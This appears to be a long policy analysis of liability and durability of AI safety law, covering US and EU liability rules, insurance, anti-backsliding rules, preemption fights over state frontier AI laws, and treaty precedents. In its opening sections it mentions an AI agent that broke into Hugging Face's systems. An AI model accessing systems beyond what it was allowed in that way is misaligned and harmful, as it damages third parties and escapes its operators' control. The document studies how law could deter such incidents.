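The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, allows a victim with at least $5,000 in losses to sue. But it generally requires intentional or knowing conduct, as Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains, and a developer may not have known what its agent was doing. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) points to a clause on recklessly caused damage that might apply to a company that switched off safeguards and left a network connection open. That clause still requires intentional access to the victim's computer, which would be hard for Hugging Face to prove against OpenAI.

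Two bills try to close this gap. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Companies that knowingly run an agent would be liable if it recklessly caused hacking damage. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley's principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". His bill is less strict, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable. Courts would have to decide which safeguards are reasonable, and competitors' practices would again be useful evidence.

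*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Crowell & Moring describe both bills as creating a right to sue over hacking incidents. Third parties need such a right more than customers do because they have no contract with the developer. They also aren't bound by the developer's contracts with its customers. Dickinson Wright report that one large provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If a customer's agent attacked a hospital, the hospital could still sue the provider, though the provider might then try to recover the money from the customer.

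Other proposals go beyond hacking. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. Victims could sue over a defective design if they proved that a reasonable alternative was feasible, or over a failure to warn, among other grounds, as Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove a defect. Developers would then have a reason to adopt any precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented, including one that no competitor had thought of. This incentive works only if the developer could afford to pay the damages.

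### Defective software in Europe

The EU already has strict liability for defective products, and a new Product Liability Directive extends it explicitly to software, including AI. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must show that a defect in the product harmed them, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

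The directive is less useful against frontier risks than this suggests. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used solely for work, or the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Hugging Face could not have used it to recover its own business losses. A developer can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Developers of poorly understood models would have good reason to use this defence, although member states may restrict it.

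The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped companies as well as individuals with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a proven fault caused a system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so that October. A company attacked by a rogue agent must therefore rely mainly on national law, which differs between member states.

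### Proving that the model caused the harm

Victims do not always need to explain how a model works to prove fault. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone. An agent that breaks into a company usually leaves records, as one did at Hugging Face.

Causation is much harder to prove when a person uses a model to do harm. Suppose a type of attacker succeeds 6 percent of the time without a model and 10 percent with one. Of every 10 successful attacks with the model, 6 would have succeeded anyway, so the chance that the model made the difference in any one case is 40 percent. Civil courts normally require proof that causation is more likely than not. All 10 victims could therefore lose, and the developer would pay nothing even though its model increased successful attacks by two thirds.

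### Harms larger than a company's assets

Even a victim who wins in court may not be paid in full if the harm exceeds the developer's assets. As in the two-developer example, the developer then has too little reason to prevent the largest disasters.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts make developers pay more for smaller accidents. Suppose a kind of carelessness leads to 1,000 minor accidents for every $1 trillion disaster. If courts added $1 billion to the damages for each minor accident, the developer would face the full expected cost of the disaster before it happened. Courts already award extra "punitive" damages for especially bad conduct, but the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that these should rarely reach ten times the victim's actual loss. For an accident that cost its victim $5 million, punitive damages would normally stay below $50 million. Courts would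 also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

Compulsory insurance is a more established answer. In the 1950s, electricity companies would not build nuclear reactors without a limit on their liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gave them one but required financial cover for victims. Private insurers initially offered only $60 million, and the government promised up to $500 million more. An industry pool later replaced the government's share for large reactors. The amounts in the table date from July 2025 and come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

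| Layer | Who pays | Maximum per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Industry pool | Owners of 95 reactors, about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| 5 percent surcharge | The same owners, about $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million |
| Anything further | Congress decides | Not fixed |

The nuclear industry's liability for one accident is capped at about $16.3 billion. Reactor owners pay into the pool only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million a year per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Collecting the full amount would therefore take more than six years. In return for the cap, owners must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

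Critics call the cap a subsidy, because owners do not pay for insurance against the worst accidents. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 involved three reactors and has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, leaving Congress to decide whether to pay the other $42 billion or more. Supporters reply that victims get a guaranteed source of money, which ordinary lawsuits might not provide. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at only about $600,000 per reactor a year, but any such estimate depends on guessing the chance of a very rare accident.

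It is harder to establish whether the cap makes owners less careful. The pool charges the owner of a wrecked reactor the same amount per reactor as an owner whose plant ran safely, so it barely penalizes the owner at fault. But that owner also loses the reactor, and the shared bill gives all owners a reason to monitor each other, as they do through INPO. American commercial reactors have operated under both capped liability and federal licensing, so nobody can observe how careful their owners would have been without the cap.

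Experts on the panel that Keith covered discussed a similar insurance scheme for AI and warned that insurers would struggle to price the risk, because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may have the same weaknesses. A pool would also have few members. If five developers had to supply $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion, and a flaw common to all their models could bring claims against every member at once. A law could still require developers to buy as much cover as insurers will sell, as Price-Anderson does for each reactor site. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect developers before an accident and charge more for weak safeguards, provided they could tell which ones were weak.

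Without such checks, a careless developer faces liability only after the damage, often long after. Insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who fled the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but the litigation did not end until 2003. An executive deciding whether to skip a safety test may not worry much about a judgment 24 years away. If an accident killed a great many people, no payment could compensate for the loss.

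## Protecting safety laws from being weakened

Lawsuits compensate victims only after the harm, so prevention mostly depends on statutes and regulations that are still in force when a dangerous model appears. A government can weaken these rules by repealing them, amending them before they take effect, overriding them with a weaker national law, or failing to enforce them. Legislatures can make this harder in several ways, but each stops only some of these moves.

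### A rule that only lets standards get stricter

An anti-backsliding rule forbids replacing a standard with a weaker one. The United States has had such a rule for household appliances since 1987. Congress tried voluntary efficiency targets in 1975, and in 1978 it told the Department of Energy to set compulsory standards. The department missed its deadlines and then decided that none of the nine priority products needed a standard. A court rejected its reasoning in 1985.

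Environmentalists and manufacturers then negotiated a compromise, which Congress enacted in 1987. The law set the first standards itself and required the Department of Energy to review them on fixed dates. It also barred the Secretary of Energy from issuing an amended standard that raises a product's maximum allowed energy use or lowers its minimum efficiency, a rule now found at 42 U.S.C. 6295(o)(1). Manufacturers benefited too, because the law overrode most state appliance standards, which had been multiplying.

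The rule's main test was *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), a case about air conditioners decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. An air conditioner's efficiency rating is the cooling it provides over a season (in British thermal units) divided by the electricity it uses (in watt-hours). Congress had set a minimum rating of 10 for the main type. On 22 January 2001, two days after George W. Bush became president, the department published a standard of 13 that his predecessor's officials had prepared. Manufacturers had until January 2006 to comply.

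The new administration postponed the standard's effective date in February, suspended it indefinitely in April and replaced it with a standard of 12 in May 2002. For a home that needs 36 million units of cooling a season, the ratings work out as follows:

| Minimum rating | Electricity per season |
|---|---|
| 10 (set by Congress) | 3,600 kWh |
| 12 (replacement) | 3,000 kWh |
| 13 (published in January 2001) | 2,769 kWh |

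The department, which had postponed the standard's effective date, argued that the anti-backsliding rule protected a standard only after that date. The court held that protection begins at publication, because the statute measures the department's deadlines and the manufacturers' preparation time from then. If protection began only at the effective date, the department could have escaped the rule by postponing any standard it disliked. The standard of 13 took effect in 2006.

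An AI law with a similar rule should therefore specify when protection begins. Illinois passed its frontier AI law in 2026, but its audit duty starts in 2028. If protection also began only in 2028, officials could weaken any detailed audit rules before then.

### What the rule cannot stop

In May 2025 the Department of Energy announced 24 actions to change its efficiency standards, mostly by loosening or removing them. It argued that the anti-backsliding rule only forbids going below the levels Congress wrote into the statute. Under that reading, the department could have moved the air conditioner standard from 13 back to 10. Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can't Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) argues that the statute's wording forbids this. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025) finds that the department's reading seems to conflict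 with the 2004 decision, but adds that few courts have interpreted the rule.

By August 2026 only two of the 24 actions had become final, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026). The legal risk may have slowed the department, although rewriting standards is slow anyway.

Congress was not bound by the rule. In 2025 it revoked three recent standards, for certain water heaters, walk-in coolers and commercial refrigerators. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets simple majorities cancel a recent regulation without a Senate filibuster. In February 2026 the House passed a bill that would let the department revoke standards too. A legislature can generally repeal what an earlier one enacted, so an anti-backsliding rule can only ensure that weakening a standard requires a public vote rather than an agency decision.

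Some American states give stronger protection to laws passed by ballot. In 2020 California's voters passed a privacy law, Proposition 24, which the legislature may amend only in ways that further the law's purpose. A frontier AI law passed by ballot could have the same protection against state legislators, but Congress could still override it.

### Do AI laws have anti-backsliding rules?

None of the three state frontier AI laws seems to contain a provision that protects it from being weakened. The FRONTIER Act has almost the opposite, a provision that would let the new Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. Each increase could release some developers from their duties.

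The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission remove a use, such as hiring, from the list of "high-risk" AI uses only if this does not reduce the overall protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act puts no equivalent limit on the Commission's power to change the 10^25 threshold for frontier models.

An anti-backsliding rule is also harder to write for AI than for appliances. Lowering an appliance standard from 13 to 12 clearly weakens it, but it is much less clear whether replacing a two-month outside test with continuous monitoring would weaken a safety framework. The rule would work best for requirements that officials can count, such as reporting deadlines, audit frequency and the compute threshold. For example, it could forbid an agency to extend a 72-hour deadline to 15 days but leave the agency free to change its testing methods.

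### Money and staff

A law can also fail because nobody enforces it. One remedy is to give the enforcing agency funding that doesn't depend on a yearly vote. Proposition 24 did this by guaranteeing California's privacy agency $10 million a year. The June 2026 draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the federal AI centre, but this is weaker protection because Congress would still have had to vote separately to provide the money.

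Guaranteed funding protected the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from hostile budget committees but not from its own leadership. Congress created the bureau in 2010 and let it draw its budget from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. But in February 2025, a new acting director told staff to stop most of their work and asked the Federal Reserve for no money for the next quarter. Congress also cut the bureau's maximum budget by nearly half that July.

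Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in and sue developers for breaking the federal rules, which would help if federal officials stopped enforcing them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defended a similar arrangement in the June draft, arguing that the federal government should not be "a single point of failure". State enforcement would not help if federal officials weakened the rules themselves.

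### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California dropped most of the stricter duties in its first frontier AI bill before enacting a law. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and called for regulation based on more evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. An expert group then recommended an approach centred on transparency, and SB 53 followed in 2025. The table draws on the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) for what the legislature dropped or reduced, and on Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* for the ban on unsafe release.

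| SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down completely | Dropped | Neither |
| Safety measures in place before training starts | Dropped | Neither |
| No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Dropped | Neither, though New York's legislature first passed such a ban |
| Yearly independent audit | Dropped | Illinois, from 2028 |
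| Incident reports within 72 hours | 15 days | Both, from 2027 |
| Penalty of up to 10 percent of a model's compute cost, then 30 percent | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

For a model with a compute cost of $500 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $50 million to $1 million. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would also have let the Attorney General update the law's definitions by regulation, but the final act leaves such updates to the legislature.

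SB 1047 never became law, so California lost no protection it already had. A supporter of SB 53 could reasonably argue that a modest law in force protects people better than an ambitious bill that the governor rejects. Two of the lost duties, audits and fast reporting, have since returned in other states. This was possible only because Congress had not stopped states from passing stricter laws.

### New York's amended RAISE Act

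New York weakened its RAISE Act after the legislature had passed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendment in March 2026. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call the act's rapid move towards the text of California's law the "Sacramento Effect".

Besides lowering the penalties and narrowing the definition of an incident, New York removed the act's ban on releasing a model that creates "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", which was the original act's closest equivalent to an outcome rule. New York also changed which companies and models the act covers. The original applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models, and it covered some cheaper models trained using a frontier model's knowledge, a method called distillation. The amended act reserves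 its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A developer that had spent $150 million on that computing power and had $300 million in revenue would have had all of the original duties, but now has only a few.

The amendment also added some protections from California's text, namely more detailed frameworks, public transparency reports and coverage of internal use, and it kept New York's 72-hour deadline. On balance it weakened the act, mainly by removing the only rule that could have kept a dangerous model off the market. No American-style anti-backsliding rule would have prevented this, because the legislature made the change itself.

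### The EU Omnibus

The EU's Omnibus law of July 2026 delayed large parts of the AI Act. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Duties | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first group of duties would have applied. It also strengthened the Act in one area by banning, from December 2026, AI tools that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images.

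The delays did not cover the duties for frontier models or the Commission's power to enforce them, which began on schedule in August 2026. One likely reason is that the frontier code of practice was ready in time, whereas the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, which the Commission used to justify the delay. A law that leaves its details to a later document is therefore easier to postpone if that document is late.

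### Preemption in the United States

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets stricter state laws stand, while a ceiling overrides them. In 2025 Republicans in Congress went further and proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

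The White House then tried other approaches. In November President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving part of a federal broadband programme's funding. The order relied on lawsuits and financial pressure because an executive order cannot override a state law by itself.

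White House pressure probably helped stop Utah's HB 286, although bills also fail for local reasons. The bill, sponsored by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It had passed a House committee without dissent, but on 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill then died in the Senate, while *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew it and plans to bring it back.

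The June 2026 draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan was the first of these federal efforts to offer substantial safety rules in exchange for preemption. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It would have "federalized" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to a document from Trahan's office quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states objected that technology companies would use the preemption clause in court to get other laws struck down.

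Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it harmful overall because it would preempt state laws. Its preemption clause uses the phrase "specifically regulating", which appears in no existing preemption law, so nobody could be sure how much state law the clause would override. Bullock would have accepted federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports that replaced only state rules on the same subjects.

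Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, came close to that trade. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in those three areas, but preserve general laws and rules protecting minors. The sponsors' summary lists all three state frontier laws as targets, although the word "new" could be read as sparing laws already passed. The clause is narrower than the June draft's but has no expiry date.

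The appliance law also combined a national standard with preemption, but it stopped federal officials from loosening the standard. The FRONTIER Act has no such protection. If a future Under Secretary relaxed the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, section 9(b) would stop California from restoring them.

### The midterms and the new floor

In the 3 November 2026 elections, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would turn section 9(b) into a floor, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. She has not published the full text.

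Suppose the federal law required a yearly audit by a company the developer chooses, and Illinois passed a law under which the state chooses the auditor. Section 9(b) as introduced would block the Illinois law, while a floor would let it stand. The comparison would be harder if a state required reports within 72 hours, instead of the federal 24, but covered many more kinds of incident. A court would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or one provision at a time.

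The election makes a broad ceiling much less likely but doesn't guarantee a floor. Senate Democrats need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto with every member voting would take 290 votes in the House, about 31 more than Democrats have, and 67 in the Senate, about 11 more. On the panel Keith covered, Fiefia and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center both said they did not expect a comprehensive AI law within a year.

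### The cost of conflicting rules

Opponents of state regulation have a serious argument about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced by state legislators in 2025, and 131 enacted. Its president, Matt Schruers, gave the example of a law that makes conflicting demands by requiring companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can collect or keep to do it. He also warned that small businesses might leave states where compliance is too difficult.

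CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity. The estimate also concerns AI laws in general, not frontier laws specifically. The three state frontier laws are nearly identical and place most duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so they create little of the burden on small firms that Schruers described.

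When frontier AI laws differ, a company can often comply with all of them by following the strictest. For example, a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. When a state law contradicts a federal one, Butler argues, courts can resolve the conflict without a broad ban on state laws. But courts cannot use federal preemption to settle a contradiction between two states' laws if no federal law covers the subject.

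Another objection is that one state's strict rule can determine what people in the other 49 can use, although they had no vote on it, because developers usually sell the same model nationwide. The White House made a related point in its March 2026 framework, which calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. California applies similar reasoning to its own cities, since SB 53 overrides local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers. The objection is a good reason for Congress to set national rules, but it doesn't justify blocking state rules before Congress has set any.

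### When is a practice ready to be locked in?

Early rules may also lock in bad practices. If a law requires a particular test, companies will keep running it after researchers find a better one, and some will treat passing it as proof of safety. An anti-backsliding rule could make this worse by preventing an agency from dropping a safeguard that turns out to be useless.

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year. If it works, it prevents $25 million of expected harm a year, for a net gain of $150 million over ten years. If it doesn't work, it prevents nothing, and the agency finds this out after one year. With a 30 percent chance that it works, the expected value is

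- if the agency can drop a failed safeguard: 0.3 × 150 − 0.7 × 10 = $38 million
- if the agency must keep it for ten years: 0.3 × 150 − 0.7 × 100 = −$25 million

A strict anti-backsliding rule could discourage an agency from adopting promising safeguards that are worth trying only if the agency can drop them later.

But flexibility also lets a later government drop a safeguard that works. Let p be the chance that the safeguard works, and r the chance that a later government drops a working one after the first year, which would reduce its net gain from $150 million to $15 million. Locking the safeguard in is then better than leaving it flexible if

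135·r·p > 90·(1 − p)

When p is 90 percent, locking in a rule is better if r is above about 7 percent. When p is 50 percent, r must be above 67 percent, and when p is 30 percent, locking in the rule is never better. By this reasoning, legislatures should lock in well-understood duties, such as publishing a framework and reporting incidents, and leave particular tests open to change.

Scheduled revision is the usual compromise, but the appliance programme shows that agencies can miss their deadlines. The Department of Energy must review each standard within six years, but its 2021 report listed 33 overdue rulemakings, about half of the programme. The standard for computer-room air conditioners went roughly 11 years between revisions. A frontier AI rule left unrevised for that long would be badly out of date. Lawsuits have helped to enforce the schedule. A court ordered the department to issue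 four rules that officials had signed in 2016 but never published, and in a later settlement the department agreed to issue 20 more in 2023 and 2024. An AI law with review dates should also let outsiders sue when the agency misses one.

A standard that is due for review stays in force if the review is late, but one with an expiry date lapses if legislators don't renew it in time. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyberattacks, lapsed on 30 September 2025 although many members of both parties wanted to keep it. Congress revived it in November, but a long-term renewal was still stalled in June 2026, partly because of objections to a federal cybersecurity agency, according to Roll Call. However, an expiry date can win votes from sceptical legislators, and it forces Congress to look at the law again.

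The June draft's safety duties and its preemption of state laws would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. States would then have regained the power to replace the federal duties, but writing new laws could have taken a year or more. Congress could avoid this gap by putting an expiry date only on the preemption.

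## How treaties fixed safety rules for other technologies

Even a national safety law that is secure from repeal can leave people exposed to a model trained abroad. Governments have faced the same problem with chemicals, aircraft, ships, weapons and banks, and have usually dealt with it through a treaty or a standing international body. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it (formally agree to be bound after signing). No world authority can fine a state for staying out, so the treaty has to make joining and complying worthwhile.

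An agreement keeps safety rules in place mainly through its procedure for changing them, its means of checking compliance, the losses it imposes on outsiders and the benefits it gives members. In the two-developer example, each company dropped its safeguard until an expected fine made keeping it the better choice. Between states, a trade ban can replace the fine, and money or market access can reward compliance.

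### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The first treaty, the Vienna Convention of March 1985, committed its members to research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and took effect on 1 January 1989.

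The original text of the Montreal Protocol, which Britain's foreign ministry published as FCDO (1990), required only a 50 percent cut in CFCs from the 1986 level. The table compares it with a later version, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), which includes the changes members made afterwards. The dates are for richer countries. Developing countries had until 2010 to stop using CFCs and halons.

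| Chemicals | Limit in 1987 | Later limit |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Half the 1986 level from mid-1998 | A quarter of the 1986 level from 1994, zero from 1996 |
| Halons, used in fire extinguishers | The 1986 level from 1992 | Zero from 1994 |
| HCFCs, an early substitute for CFCs | None | A tenth of the starting level from 2015, zero from 2030 |

The limits apply to both production and consumption, and the treaty defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports. A country therefore can't comply by closing its own factories and buying the same gases abroad.

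Members tightened the limits on chemicals already in the treaty through a procedure called adjustment, described in UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*. A proposal must reach members at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. They must try to agree by consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. The decision needs no ratification and binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after the official notification. For example, the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) records that changes adopted on 7 December 1995 took effect for all members on 5 August 1996.

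If 100 developing and 50 richer countries voted, a proposal would need 100 votes, including at least 51 from developing countries and 26 from richer ones, so neither group could impose a cut on the other. An earlier version of the article, also published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, instead required the majority to represent half of all consumption, which gave the largest users more power.

The Protocol's members do not seem to have needed the vote. When two countries competed for a committee seat in July 2026, a UNEP Ozone Secretariat meeting report recorded a warning that a vote would be the first failure of consensus in the Protocol's history. The voting rule may still have helped them reach consensus, since a country that expects to lose a vote has a reason to bargain.

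An adjustment takes effect for every member of the Montreal Protocol within months, but it cannot bring a new chemical under the treaty. That takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In October 2016 members adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs don't harm the ozone layer, but some warm the climate thousands of times more than the same amount of carbon dioxide. Ten years later, 176 of the Protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*.

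### Trade bans and money

UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* sets out the Protocol's trade penalties for countries that did not join. From 1990 members had to ban imports of the original controlled chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 exports to them. Later provisions covered products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed outside to keep making CFCs would therefore have lost most of its foreign customers as membership grew.

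The Montreal Protocol's bans on trade with non-members had two aims, to draw countries into the treaty and to stop production from moving to countries outside it. Duncan Brack, who has studied the Protocol's trade rules, reports that the negotiators later disagreed about which aim mattered more. A non-member can escape the bans if it submits data and a meeting of the members finds that it complies with the limits, so the bans punish countries for breaking the limits rather than for refusing to sign.

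A state that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as a non-member for that chemical. This rule could put pressure on the 22 countries outside the Kigali Amendment to join, but the amendment's trade bans do not begin until 2033.

Poorer members also receive money from a Multilateral Fund, which has paid their extra costs of switching to safer chemicals since 1991. If CFC equipment for a refrigerator factory cost $3 million and safer equipment cost $5 million, the Fund could cover the $2 million difference. According to the Fund, members decide every three years how much to contribute. They provided a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

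For 2027–2029 they agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left unspent from earlier. The Protocol's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to an earlier allAfrica report, so the new total covers at most 57 percent of it. A treaty that pays countries to take part depends on donors to fund it.

### Checking reports against the air

Members must report their figures and require licences for imports and exports, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*. A committee examines cases of non-compliance and usually proposes a plan to fix them before anyone considers penalties. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that members adopted nine of the committee's proposed decisions in November 2025. When Russia could not stop producing CFCs on time in the 1990s, other members restricted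 its exports and helped pay to close its factories, and production ended in 2000.

Governments can misreport, but anyone can measure the gases in the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Another team traced 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply. A similar gap between reports and measurements now exists for HFC-23, an industrial by-product. IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, calls such discrepancies one of the more contentious issues at the members' 2025 meeting.

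The UN's weather agency, WMO, reports that the Montreal Protocol has ended more than 99 percent of the production and consumption of controlled ozone-depleting chemicals. KT Press puts the figure at 99.5 percent. WMO expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about the middle of this century.

Some of the reduction in CFCs would probably have happened without the treaty. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the planned cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if it acted alone, mostly by preventing skin cancer. On those figures, the United States, the leading producer, did not face a prisoner's dilemma. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, could also expect to sell substitutes. The treaty's design still mattered because other countries faced different costs and could have taken over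 production that the United States gave up.

### Civil aviation: permission to differ, at a price

Safety rules for international flying rest on the Chicago Convention of 1944, which created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The convention's 19 annexes set detailed standards for such things as pilots' licences and aircraft maintenance. ICAO's Council, a group of elected states, adopts changes to an annex by a two-thirds vote. Under Article 90, the changes take effect after three months, or longer if the Council decides, unless a majority of ICAO's member states disapproves.

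However, Article 38 allows a state that finds a standard impractical to follow a different rule if it notifies ICAO. Such exceptions could weaken the system, but the convention gives states a reason to avoid them. Other states have to recognise a pilot's licence or an aircraft's safety certificate only if it meets the minimum standards. If a pilot was licensed under a weaker medical rule, for instance, Articles 39 and 40 require the licence to state the shortfall, and the pilot needs permission from every foreign country on the route.

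The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has audited its member states since 1999, mostly checking whether each government can supervise its airlines rather than inspecting the airlines themselves. ICAO publishes the scores and any serious unresolved problems, but it cannot fine anyone or stop a flight.

Governments can enforce the safety standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) by restricting foreign airlines. The United States has rated foreign regulators against these standards since 1992. If it finds that a country falls short, that country's airlines may not open new routes to the United States. Since 2006, the EU has published a list of airlines that it bans or restricts.

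An ICAO audit of Thailand in early 2015 found that the country's regulator had not properly certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating that December. Thailand set up a new regulator and certified its airlines again. ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017, but the United States did not restore its rating until April 2025.

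A country can therefore remain a member in good standing and still lose business if its supervision is poor. The weakness of this arrangement is that powerful states judge the others. A small country could hardly restrict American airlines the way the United States restricted Thailand's.

### Tacit acceptance at sea

Countries agreed on the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) in 1914, after the *Titanic* sank. The 1960 version was hard to update because two-thirds of the members had to formally accept an amendment before it took effect. Members adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none received enough acceptances. Most governments had not objected to the amendments but had not completed the paperwork to accept them.

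The 1974 version began counting a member's silence as acceptance rather than refusal, a method called tacit acceptance. Under Article VIII, once members adopt a technical amendment by a two-thirds vote, it is treated as accepted on a fixed date, normally two years later and never less than one. The exception is if more than a third of the members object, or if the objecting members together have at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. An accepted amendment takes effect six months after the acceptance date.

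In a convention with 150 members, the old rule required 100 governments to accept an amendment before it took effect, while under the new rule it takes effect unless 51 governments object. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, members adopted a new security code for ships and ports in December 2002, and it was in force by July 2004.

A government can avoid being bound by a SOLAS amendment only by objecting openly before a deadline. This option makes SOLAS less strict than the Montreal Protocol. The EU's delegated acts, through which the Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold, similarly take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects in time.

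The tonnage test protects the states that would bear most of the cost. A similar test for AI, based on computing power, would probably let the United States block any change alone, because American companies own most of the largest AI data centres.

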